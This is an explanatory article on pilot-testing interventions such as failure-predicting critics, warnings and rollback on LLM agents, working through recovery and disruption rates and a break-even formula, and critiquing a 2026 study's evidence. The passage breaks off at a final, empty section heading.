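# Pilot studies of interventions on LLM agents: estimating benefit and harm before deployment

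## What it means to intervene in an agent's run, and what a pilot has to decide

An intervention on an LLM agent is anything introduced from outside while the agent is working to change its course, such as a warning message or a forced return to an earlier point. Developers add interventions to save attempts that are going wrong, but the same interventions can spoil attempts that were going well, so it isn't safe to assume that switching one on will raise the success rate. A pilot study is a small trial of an intervention before it goes into regular use. The team has the agent attempt each of a few dozen tasks with the intervention off and again with it on, then compares the results.

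### Agents, tasks and runs

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, decides what to do and other software carries it out. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model starts with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot. It writes some reasoning and picks an action, such as a mouse click or a call to a search tool. The environment returns a new observation, the software adds it to the record of the run, and the model picks its next action from the goal and the record so far. Because each choice depends on the record, inserting one sentence at step 4 can change everything from step 5 onward.

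The harness is the software around the model. It passes observations to the model, executes the model's actions and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Most interventions change the harness and leave the model unchanged.

A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a stated criterion of success. For example, the agent might have to fix a bug so that specified tests pass, or name the year a certain radio show began. A run, also called a "trial" or "trajectory" in some papers, is one attempt at one task. It ends when the agent gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. The baseline is the same agent without the intervention.

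The step limit caps the length of a run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, allowed 15 actions and at most three interventions per run. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, allowed 49 model turns and 64 environment actions. An agent that reaches the limit without finishing has failed, even if it was one action away from the answer. An intervention that makes the agent double-check its work therefore uses steps the agent may need to finish.

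In a pilot, each run counts as a success or a failure, usually depending on the state of things at the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying that it has booked the flight, and the outcome to score is whether the reservation exists in the database. Coding tasks are usually graded with automatic tests. Where no such check is available, a second language model or a person judges the result against written criteria. Graders make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected solution did.

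An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, because a model's outputs vary between runs. Anthropic describes each task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. A difference between two runs of the same task may therefore have nothing to do with the intervention.

### Common interventions

The simplest intervention is to append a warning. In the experiments of Vasudev and colleagues, the agent's action went ahead, and the harness then added the message "The LLM critic model predicts this action may lead to task failure" to the record, followed by a request to reconsider. Warnings can be much more specific. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents at Meta. In one example, an agent keeps re-reading a file that has not changed, and the system inserts an instruction to stop and reuse the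 contents already in the record.

Rollback, which undoes the agent's last action, is more forceful. The harness restores the environment to its state before that action and lets the agent choose again. For example, if an agent in a simulated kitchen has just put a mug in the wrong cupboard, after a rollback it is holding the mug again and can pick another cupboard. Rollback is easy in simulations and code repositories, but not when the action was sending an email.

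Sometimes an agent goes wrong because it is acting on old information. Xiao and colleagues deliberately caused this problem in text-based household tasks by showing the agent the observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. They then refreshed the observation by having the harness carry out an extra "look" action and add the result to the record.

A harness can also wait for an attempt to fail, then give the agent an error report and have it try again. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studies language models that write programs to control a robot. When the robot's gripper fails to secure an object, the harness adds guidance to the retry prompt (grasp at the object's centre, with the gripper empty) and the model writes a new program. The study also includes a condition in which the model gets the retry prompt without feedback, because a second try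 will sometimes work by luck. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), where agents received an evaluator's feedback and up to two retries, 24.75% of retried runs eventually passed with one model and 27.63% with another. Those percentages alone do not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of retrying.

The decision to intervene can follow a fixed rule, such as "after every failed test", but often it comes from a detector, which is a model or rule that watches the run and predicts failure. Vasudev and colleagues use a small language model, which they call a critic, to estimate the probability of failure, and the harness intervenes when the estimate goes above 0.6. In the system at Meta, a language model inspects the record at regular intervals for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as loops and departures from the user's instructions.

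### Predicting failure and improving outcomes

Even if a detector predicts failure well, acting on its predictions may not improve outcomes, though it is easy to assume that it will.

Researchers usually measure how well a detector predicts failure by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that ranks every failing run above every successful run scores 1.0.

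A detector can predict failures accurately even when the intervention it triggers prevents none of them. Suppose a company's agent files expense reports, and 40 of 100 runs fail, all because the agent has no password for the accounts database. A detector flags 39 of the 40 failing runs and one of the 60 successful ones, for an AUROC of about 0.98. Each time it flags a run, the harness prompts the agent to reconsider its approach. The 39 failing runs still fail because the agent has no password, and the successful run takes an extra step but finishes anyway. The number of successes stays at 60, and the company pays for the extra steps.

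Now suppose the same company has a poor detector, which flags 20 of the 40 failing runs and 15 of the 60 good ones, for an AUROC of 0.625. This time the harness responds to a flag by supplying the password, and that response accounts for the entire difference in outcome. The 20 flagged failing runs succeed, the 15 flagged good runs carry on as before, and the total number of successes rises from 60 to 80.

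Xiao and colleagues make the general point that noticing something looks wrong is different from predicting that a particular response will help. Their rule for when to refresh therefore estimates the chance of success both with and without a refresh. The gap between prediction and benefit also appears outside invented companies. Vasudev and colleagues found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate.

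Another reason a correct alarm may call for no action is that the agent may recover on its own. Duan and colleagues distinguish an error, which is a wrong state that may lead to failure, from the failure itself. In one of their recorded runs, an agent looking for a flight selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" into it. It recognises the problem one step later, and within a few more steps it is back on the airline's site and resumes the search. A detector that raised the alarm at the typing step would have been right about the error, but the agent didn't need help. Across the agents they studied, 54.8% of errors in desktop and browser tasks (659 of 1,202) resolved without outside help, typically within two steps, as did 32.8% (66 of 201) in a separate set of web tasks.

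AUROC can also overstate how well a detector predicts which runs will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, without looking at the run has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score. The predictor identifies the hard task, which helps in deciding how to divide computing time between tasks but not in deciding which of a task's ten runs to interrupt. When the team compared runs of the same task, monitors working early in a run had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

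Success figures for interventions need similar care. Nanda and colleagues used a model to judge whether each run recovered, meaning that the flagged misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress in the 15 steps after the intervention. By that standard, 4,723 of 5,194 runs with a single intervention recovered, or about 91%. This figure doesn't show how many of those agents would have recovered unaided or how many went on to complete the task. The team also split live traffic in half for 15 days, with the system on for one half and off for the other, and found that it reduced failed tool calls and the number of times engineers had to step in. This comparison is better evidence of an effect, but it doesn't measure how many tasks succeeded because of the system.

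### The decision, and the ways to get it wrong

At the end of a pilot the team can deploy the intervention, decide not to deploy it, or gather more data.

Deploying an intervention that lowers success is a false positive. Users lose runs that would have worked until somebody notices, which may take a while if nobody is still running the baseline for comparison. Deploying an intervention that doesn't change success is a milder false positive that adds computation and delay. Rejecting an intervention that would have helped is a false negative. The agent keeps failing on tasks it could have completed, and this loss is harder to see because the failures look like the ones the team was used to.

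Gathering more data is the right choice when the results are consistent with both benefit and harm. If the results were already clear enough, the additional runs waste money and delay the decision, which keeps a good intervention out of use or leaves the team spending more time on a bad one. How serious these mistakes are relative to each other depends on the application. A false positive is less serious for a company whose agent drafts internal summaries than for one whose agent issues refunds.

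### Statistical terms

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Xiao and colleagues' refresh rule raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, which is a gain of 3 percentage points, or about 4.3% relative to the starting rate. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and they differ more when the baseline is low. Going from 6% to 9% is also a gain of 3 points, but a relative gain of 50%.

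Sampling error is the difference between a pilot's result and the result the team would get with unlimited tasks and runs. If an agent succeeds on 60% of all the tasks a company might give it, and the team runs it once on each of 50 tasks drawn at random, the number of successes will usually not be exactly 30. In about 19 out of 20 such pilots, it will be between 24 and 36 (48% to 72%), even though the agent is the same every time.

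How much sampling error to allow for depends on what the result is supposed to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample. A team deciding whether to deploy needs the second estimate, because it cares about tasks it hasn't seen yet.

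A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around an estimate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Xiao and colleagues report a 95% interval from 0.67 to 5.67 for their gain of 3 points. The true gain could be close to nothing or nearly six points, but harm is hard to reconcile with the data. In another of their comparisons, on 93 tasks, refreshing immediately after an out-of-date observation raised success by 7.53 points, with an interval from −3.23 to 18.28. This estimate is more than twice as large, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker because the interval includes zero and a modest amount of harm. A team with only the second result would have good reason to gather more data.

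Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A pilot with 80% power for a gain of 10 points would detect such a gain in four out of five repetitions, on average. More tasks give more power but cost more money, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, advises evaluators to consider both when choosing the number of test items and trials. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start early in an agent's development, when changes tend to have large effects, but warns that more mature agents may need larger tests to detect smaller effects. An intervention that saves a net two or three runs in a hundred has a small effect, so finding no difference in a 50-task pilot is weak evidence that the intervention doesn't work.

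## Failure, recovery and disruption rates and the break-even condition

Two runs of the same task form a matched pair if one has the intervention, the other doesn't, and they are otherwise identical. Each pair in a pilot falls into one of four groups, and the sizes of these groups are enough to calculate how often the intervention helped, how often it hurt, and how much it changed the success rate.

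### The table of paired outcomes

Vasudev and colleagues published the counts for one set of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The agent, which ran on the small open-weight model Qwen-3-8B, answered 58 questions correctly on its own and 54 when the critic could intervene.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
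| **Baseline fails** | A = 35 | C = 7 (recoveries) | F = 42 |
| **Baseline succeeds** | B = 11 (disruptions) | D = 47 | S = 58 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | N = 100 |

A recovery is a pair in which the baseline run fails and the run with the intervention succeeds. In one of the seven recoveries, the baseline agent guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals. With interventions, it looked this up and correctly answered Seals. A disruption is a pair in which the baseline run succeeds and the run with the intervention fails. In one disruption, the question was when a radio variety show was created. The baseline agent immediately gave the right year, 1974, but under three interventions it searched at length and settled on 2004.

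The recoveries and disruptions make up the 18 discordant pairs. The other 82 pairs ended the same way with and without the intervention, so they don't contribute to the difference between 58 and 54.

Three rates follow from the table:

- The failure rate p is the share of baseline runs that fail: F/N = 42/100 = 42%.
- The recovery rate r is the share of baseline failures that the intervention turns into successes: C/F = 7/42 = 16.7%.
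- The disruption rate d is the share of baseline successes that the intervention turns into failures: B/S = 11/58 = 19.0%.

Some papers divide by all tasks instead. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies how upgrading a model can break predictions that the old version got right, defines its "negative flip rate" this way. For the HotPotQA counts, the negative flip rate would be 11%, compared with a disruption rate of 19.0%. Xiao and colleagues also average their rescues and harms over all tasks, so their rates can't be used directly in the formulas below.

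A team can't fill in the table from the two success rates alone. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems but had 183 right after reviewing its own answers. The net loss of eight could come from eight disruptions and no recoveries, or from 17 disruptions and nine recoveries. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, the recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

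### The net effect and the break-even failure rate

The net effect Δ is the success rate with the intervention minus the success rate without it. Each recovery adds one success and each disruption removes one, so

Δ = (C − B)/N

which in the example is (7 − 11)/100, or −4 percentage points.

To write Δ in terms of the rates, start with the p·N baseline runs that fail. A fraction r of them recover, so C = p·r·N. The remaining (1 − p)·N baseline runs succeed, and the intervention spoils a fraction d of them, so B = (1 − p)·d·N. Substituting both and cancelling N gives

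Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

For the HotPotQA run, the formula gives 0.42 × 0.167 − 0.58 × 0.190 = 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04, as before. The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any set of matched pairs, whatever the agent or the intervention. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on swapping parts of agents, restates it with its one condition, that both outcomes are available for comparison.

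The break-even failure rate p* is the value of p at which gains and losses cancel. Setting Δ to zero gives p·r = (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(r + d) = d, and therefore

p* = d/(r + d)

In the example, p* is 0.190/(0.167 + 0.190), or about 53%. The agent's failure rate of 42% is below that, and the intervention lowered its success rate.

One more rearrangement is useful. Multiplying out the formula for Δ gives (r + d)·p − d, and since d equals (r + d)·p*,

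Δ = (r + d)·(p − p*)

The net effect is the distance from break-even multiplied by r + d. With the HotPotQA rates, r + d is 0.356, so each 10 percentage points of distance from break-even changes the success rate by about 3.6 points.

Break-even becomes much harder to reach as the baseline improves, because there are fewer failures to recover and more successes to disrupt. An intervention raises success only if r/d is greater than (1 − p)/p, the ratio of baseline successes to baseline failures. Reitich calculates this ratio as 3 for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. For the latter agent, if the intervention disrupts more than one in 19 of the runs that would have succeeded, it does net harm even if it recovers every failure.

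Comparing the recovery rate r directly with the disruption rate d is therefore a mistake unless about half the baseline runs fail. In one of Reitich's experiments, the language model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (39.5%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27.2%). Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, even though the recovery rate was higher than the disruption rate.

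When most runs fail, recoveries can outnumber disruptions even if the disruption rate d is higher than the recovery rate r. Vasudev and colleagues at one point treat "more recoveries than disruptions" as the same thing as d/r < 1, but their own pilot on simulated household tasks is a counterexample. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, yet recoveries outnumbered disruptions because roughly 89% of baseline runs failed.

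*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a model that revises its answer repeatedly, with the same chances of repair and damage in every round. Its success rate settles at the break-even level, r/(r + d), which is 1 − p*. With the HotPotQA rates, purely as arithmetic, that level is 47%. An agent starting at 58% would drop to 54% after one round and about 51% after two, while an agent starting at 30% would climb towards 47%.

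### The threshold and the raw count

If a team calculates p and p* from the same pilot sample, finding that p is above p* adds no evidence that the intervention works beyond the raw count.

Suppose the sample has at least one baseline failure, one baseline success and one discordant pair, so that p* exists. Then r + d is positive, and by the last identity Δ has the same sign as p − p*. Since Δ also equals (C − B)/N, it has the same sign as C − B. So p is greater than p* exactly when C is greater than B, that is, when recoveries outnumber disruptions.

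In the HotPotQA run, the failure rate (42%) being below the break-even threshold (53%) is therefore equivalent to the intervention rescuing fewer runs (7) than it spoiled (11). The drop in success rate from 58% to 54% already shows this. The three rates help explain the drop because they separate having too few failures to rescue from tending to spoil good runs, but the threshold adds no information about the sign of the observed difference.

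The threshold is informative when the team applies it to a failure rate other than the pilot's. Suppose the team plans to use the same agent on harder questions, not tested in the pilot, where 70% of baseline runs fail. With r at 16.7% and d at 19.0%, the predicted net effect is 0.356 × (0.70 − 0.53), a gain of about 6 points. On easier questions with a failure rate of 20%, which the pilot also did not test, the predicted effect is a loss of about 12 points.

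Both predictions assume that r and d stay fixed while p changes. A pilot that yields one value of each rate can't test this assumption, and it could easily be false. A model might fail on harder questions for different reasons, such as missing knowledge that no warning can supply, and then r would drop as p rose. Reitich describes the two rates as measurements specific to the operation, tasks, inputs and success rule, not as fixed properties of a model.

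### Missing and very small rates

If every baseline run succeeds, r is undefined because its denominator, the number of failed runs, is zero. If every baseline run fails, d is undefined because there are no successful runs to divide by. The net effect Δ is still defined in both cases. Reitich sets the term containing the undefined rate to zero, which gives Δ = −d when every baseline run succeeds and Δ = r when every baseline run fails.

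Vasudev and colleagues call these cases trivial deployment decisions. That is fair if the agent will always succeed or always fail, since the intervention can't help in the first case or hurt in the second. It is less fair for a small pilot. If all 20 baseline runs fail, the intervention can't look harmful, even if it would ruin runs that were going well. If the agent then succeeds on one task in ten after deployment, the team has no information about how the intervention will affect those successes.

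Nearly empty groups cause a milder version of the same problem. In one set of 30 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on only five at baseline, so a single disruption changes d by 20 percentage points. Some analysts stabilize such estimates by adding a small constant to the counts. Reitich adds half a case to each outcome, which gives a group with three failures and no recoveries an estimated recovery rate of 12.5%. That rate comes entirely from the adjustment, and the identity for Δ no longer holds exactly with adjusted rates.

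When r is close to zero and d is not, p* is close to 100%, because the intervention recovers too few failures to offset the successes it disrupts. Vasudev and colleagues examined this case by having models write software patches in a single attempt, with no tools and no chance to debug. Although Qwen-3-8B failed on 90% of these tasks, the warning left its success rate unchanged and rollback lowered it by 2.2 points. The team had predicted neutral or negative effects, and the results are consistent with that. But the test was weak, since with 30 tasks attempted three times each, it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

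At the other extreme, an intervention that can't disrupt anything has a p* of zero and is worth having at any failure rate above zero, ignoring overhead. In a variant of the GPT-4 experiment, the procedure checked each answer against the correct one and asked for revisions only where the answer was wrong. This made disruption impossible, so the rise from 191 to 195 right answers came from exactly four recoveries. The procedure needs the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has.

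If both rates are tiny, p* can take almost any value and means little. With r at 0.5% and d at 0.1%, p* is 17%, and with the two values swapped it is 83%. The net effect can't exceed half a percentage point in either direction, because both rates are so small. If both rates are exactly zero, p* is undefined. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports such a case. OLMo-3-7B reviewed its answers to 1,319 arithmetic problems under a rule that kept the original answer by default. It got 533 right both before and after review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

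### Rates per task and rates per intervention

The rates r and d are fractions of tasks. The denominator of r includes every baseline failure, even those the detector missed. Many papers instead report the share of interventions that had a good result, and using that share in the formula for p* can reverse the decision.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) relates the rates per task to the rates per triggered run for models that revise an answer only when their confidence in it is low. The recovery rate per task is the share of wrong answers that trigger a revision, multiplied by the share of those revisions that fix the answer. The disruption rate splits in the same way. Suppose a detector fires in 60% of an agent's failing runs and saves a quarter of those, but also fires in 10% of the successful runs and ruins half of those. Per task, r is 15% and d is 5%, so the break-even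 failure rate p* is 25%. Using the rates per triggered run, 25% and 50%, the same formula gives 67%. If the agent fails 40% of the time, the intervention raises its success rate by 3 points, but a team using the 67% threshold would reject it.

The split also shows that a more accurate detector lowers d by firing less often on runs that would succeed without intervention, even if each intervention is just as disruptive. For agents, the split is only approximate because the two runs in a pair are separate attempts, and their outcomes can differ even when the detector never fires.

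The gap widens when runs have several interventions. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses an agent's failed run and guides a new attempt. The study compared new attempts with and without live interventions on banking tasks that had initially failed. Thirteen tasks succeeded only with the interventions and three only without them. The 13 averaged 11.3 interventions each, or about 147 in total. Dividing 13 successes by 147 interventions gives a rate of 9%, although all 13 tasks succeeded.

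Rates per intervention also often measure something other than the final outcome. For that reason, the 91% recovery figure from Nanda and colleagues, which fell to 79% among runs with several interventions, does not estimate r. Its denominator also includes runs that would have succeeded anyway. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, measured both behaviour and outcomes in 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. They gave coding agents reminders and other help when the agents got stuck in unproductive patterns. Depending on the setting, the agents substantively changed course after 62% to 91% of well-founded triggers, but the share of bugs they fixed stayed close to the baseline.

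The identity for Δ can be used to check published rates. In a table covering HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues list 58 recoveries from 234 baseline failures and 13 disruptions from 89 baseline successes for the model GLM-4.7. If these were matched pairs, the intervention would have raised success by 45 in 323, or about 14 points. Yet in their main results, no form of intervention raised GLM-4.7's success on either benchmark. The counts also imply a baseline success rate of 28%, but the model averaged 70% on one benchmark and 34% on the other, so any mixture of the two would be at least 34%. The paper describes the rates as per task in one passage but calls the same recovery rates "per-intervention" in another. Whatever the counts represent, they can't give a valid p* for tasks. The HotPotQA example above is consistent with the identity, because 58 − 11 + 7 is 54, the success count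 reported for one of the rollback settings.

### Equal net effects with different numbers of disruptions

Two interventions can have the same Δ and differ greatly in how many outcomes they change. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports two examples in which models reviewed their own answers. Deepseek-67B scored 69.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions both before and after review. The review fixed 23.4% of its wrong answers and spoiled 10.1% of its right ones, or about 70 recoveries and 70 disruptions per thousand questions. Mistral-7B scored 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice questions both before and after review, but its rates were 2.3% and 1.6%, or about nine of each per thousand.

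A team looking only at averages would call both reviews useless. One reason to distinguish them is that disruptions hit work that was going well. A customer whose refund would have gone through without the review isn't helped when another customer's refund is rescued, and a disruption may do more harm than a recovery does good. Xiao and colleagues accounted for this when choosing the settings for their refresh rule, allowing it to spoil at most 2% of the runs in which the agent's information was correct.

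This choice also arises in their results. Their rule gained 3 points, from 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions over 300 test runs. A simpler rule, which refreshed about as often but only checked whether the observation looked wrong, gained 2 points, from 6 recoveries and no disruptions. The 95% interval for the difference in net effect runs from −0.67 to 2.67 points, so the data don't establish that the first rule is better on average. A team that cares mainly about protecting good runs could reasonably prefer the second, though a difference of two disruptions is also weak evidence that it disrupts fewer runs.

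An intervention that recovers many failing runs but disrupts many successful ones can still be useful if the team can tell in advance which runs will benefit and intervene only in those. Selecting runs this way gains almost nothing if the intervention rarely changes the outcome. Zhang found that having Qwen2.5-7B revise all its answers to yes-or-no questions cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that a trained classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory, and for some other models the classifier blocked most of the useful revisions.

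However, a team may not want to rely on the groups that benefit. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, gave the model Sonnet 5 written advice for multiple-choice mathematics. Its score rose by 6.60 points on 53 questions that shared the same correct answer option and fell by 4.93 points on the other 71, so the average effect was almost zero. The pattern suggests that the advice reflected a quirk of the test. Intervening only on the first group would improve the score without making the model better at mathematics.

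Two interventions with equal net effects at one failure rate can have different net effects at another. The Deepseek and Mistral reviews both break even, but r + d is 33.5% for the first and 3.9% for the second. If the failure rate rose by 10 points and r and d stayed fixed, the net effect would rise by about 3.4 points for the Deepseek review and about 0.4 points for the Mistral review. If the failure rate fell by 10 points, the net effects would fall by the same amounts.

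## The 2026 study that proposed a 50-task pilot

In a February 2026 preprint, Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer proposed estimating recovery and disruption on a few dozen tasks, and deploying an intervention only if the agent's failure rate is above the break-even rate. They argue that an accurate failure detector can badly harm the performance of the agent it monitors, and that a pilot of about 50 tasks can warn a team in advance. The evidence for this harm is strong, but the pilot was tested in only one trial, with one agent. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but its estimate of the size was far off.

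### The critic, the agents and the tasks

The critic is a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model small enough to check an agent's steps without much delay. The team trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, labelling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. The critic therefore learns to predict whether a run will fail, not whether the latest action was a mistake, but rollback undoes the latest action anyway.

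On 1,372 held-out samples, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936. The samples came from only 21 tasks, and the critic may have earned part of that score by recognising hard tasks, as in the two-task example earlier. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better, scoring 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 with the best of three other settings. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data. They did not test the larger critics in live runs.

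The agents ran on three models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, all in the same open-source harness. Each agent attempted 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The critic was not trained on ALFWorld. The team ran each condition with two or three random seeds. The intervention was either the generic warning described earlier (append) or a rollback.

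The team tested four variants, pairing each of the two interventions with the critic's raw and calibrated probabilities. Calibration means dividing the gap between the critic's raw scores for failure and success by a constant, T, before converting it to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Because the trigger stayed at 60%, calibration worked like a stricter threshold. For GLM-4.7, T was 8.81, so the critic intervened only when its raw probability of failure was above about 97%, and interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax-M2.1, T was 1.05, which left the threshold at about 60% and interventions per task almost unchanged (2.78 and 2.71).

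### Results on the three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Agent | Baseline success | Success across the four variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
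| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

Vasudev and colleagues highlight losses of 26 and 30 points for MiniMax-M2.1, but these are from the least harmful variant on each benchmark. With the most harmful variants, it lost 29 and 34 points. On HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 started from a similar success rate and used a critic trained in the same way, but lost at most about 4 points.

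The team concludes that how the agent reacts to interruption matters much more than the critic's accuracy. That is plausible, but three agents are too few to rule accuracy out. The critic was least accurate on MiniMax-M2.1's runs (AUROC 0.897, against 0.966 for GLM-4.7 and 0.982 for Qwen-3-8B), and MiniMax-M2.1 also received the most interventions.

Many of the smaller differences could be chance. The team's power calculation found that the study could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. No change on ALFWorld reached the threshold for that benchmark, and neither did any GAIA change for Qwen-3-8B or GLM-4.7. The published 95% intervals don't help much here, because on HotPotQA and GAIA they run from the lowest to the highest score among the repeats. They show how much scores varied on the same tasks, not how much they might vary on different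 ones.

### The pilot and its check on the full set

The pilot used Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent succeeded in 10.7% of baseline runs. The recovery rate r was about 12% and the disruption rate d was about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent failed more often than that, about 89% of the time, so the rule favoured deployment. Rollback had the largest gain in the pilot, at 4.7 points.

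These percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, with 16 successes among the 150 baseline runs, 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. The 56% disruption rate would then be nine out of 16, a very small sample, and some of the nine might have failed on a second attempt even without the intervention.

The team then ran all 202 tasks. Baseline success was 5.8%, roughly half the pilot's figure. Rollback raised success by 2.1 points with the raw critic and 1.1 with the calibrated critic, the version the team recommends for pilots. The calibrated version gained a net seven successful runs out of 606, compared with a net seven out of 150 in the pilot. Vasudev and colleagues still credit rollback with a 4.7-point gain in their discussion of the full evaluation, which matches the pilot result but none of the full results.

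Because the baseline is lower on the full set, the pilot's r and d predict a larger gain there than in the pilot, about 8 points (0.942 × 0.12 − 0.058 × 0.56). The observed gain was only one or two points, so at least one of the two rates must have differed substantially between the pilot and the full set, even though the tasks came from the same benchmark.

The result that the team presents as confirmation is for a different intervention, the raw critic with an appended warning, which raised success by 2.8 points with a p-value of 0.014. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the intervention has no effect. This one comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and it isn't adjusted for the four variants the team tried. The team's stated method of adjustment, the Holm correction, multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, which gives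 0.056, just above their cutoff of 0.05. The warning did beat the baseline in all three repeats. In the limitations section, the team fairly describes the gain as "directional evidence", but in the conclusion they call gains in this setting reliable.

The team also writes that the test "correctly anticipates outcomes" across benchmarks, but they ran a pilot before a larger evaluation only on ALFWorld. For HotPotQA and GAIA, they explain losses by comparing recoveries and disruptions in the same runs that produced the losses, so the comparison necessarily agrees with the sign of the result.

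### Early interruptions and cascades

The baseline agent often answers HotPotQA questions correctly right away, and much of the harm comes from the critic flagging those answers. The agent then drops a correct answer and starts searching, which may set off the critic again. Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they found was on a task the baseline agent had solved by step 0 or 1.

In one example, the question was which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The agent knew it was Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at step 0. The agent began a search, the critic intervened again, and the run ended after 18 steps with no answer. (The stated limit was 15 actions, so either the limit did not apply to every step or the team counted steps differently.) In the 100-question set from the earlier worked example, 78 runs had three or more interventions. A smaller failure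 followed an intervention on a yes-or-no question about two novelists. The agent returned a line of code that expressed the right comparison, and the grader marked it wrong.

MiniMax-M2.1 was especially prone to running out of steps. With interventions, the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which may account for almost all of its drop in accuracy. At baseline, 64.0% of runs were correct and 96.7% gave an answer, so about 66% of the answers were right. With interventions, about 37% of runs were correct on average and 54% gave an answer, so about 68% of the answers were right. The interventions may still have harmed the agent's reasoning, because the questions it answered may have been easier ones. Even so, a higher step limit, or an instruction to answer before the limit, might have prevented much of the loss.

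*AgentTether*, the system that guided new attempts at failed tasks, showed a similar pattern with more specific interventions. The three banking tasks that succeeded only without live interventions averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 tasks that succeeded only with them. In the disrupted runs, the agent sometimes kept re-planning instead of carrying out the required operation. However, the high counts could also be a result of the failures, since a run that is going badly triggers more interventions.

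If the harm comes entirely from runs that would have ended by step 1, an intervention that waits until after step 5 should do no harm. The team tested this with Qwen-3-8B. On HotPotQA, the late-only rule scored 53%, 4 points below the baseline. On ALFWorld, late-only rollback scored 4.3% against 5.8%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the results neither support nor refute the explanation.

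### When to intervene and what to tell the agent

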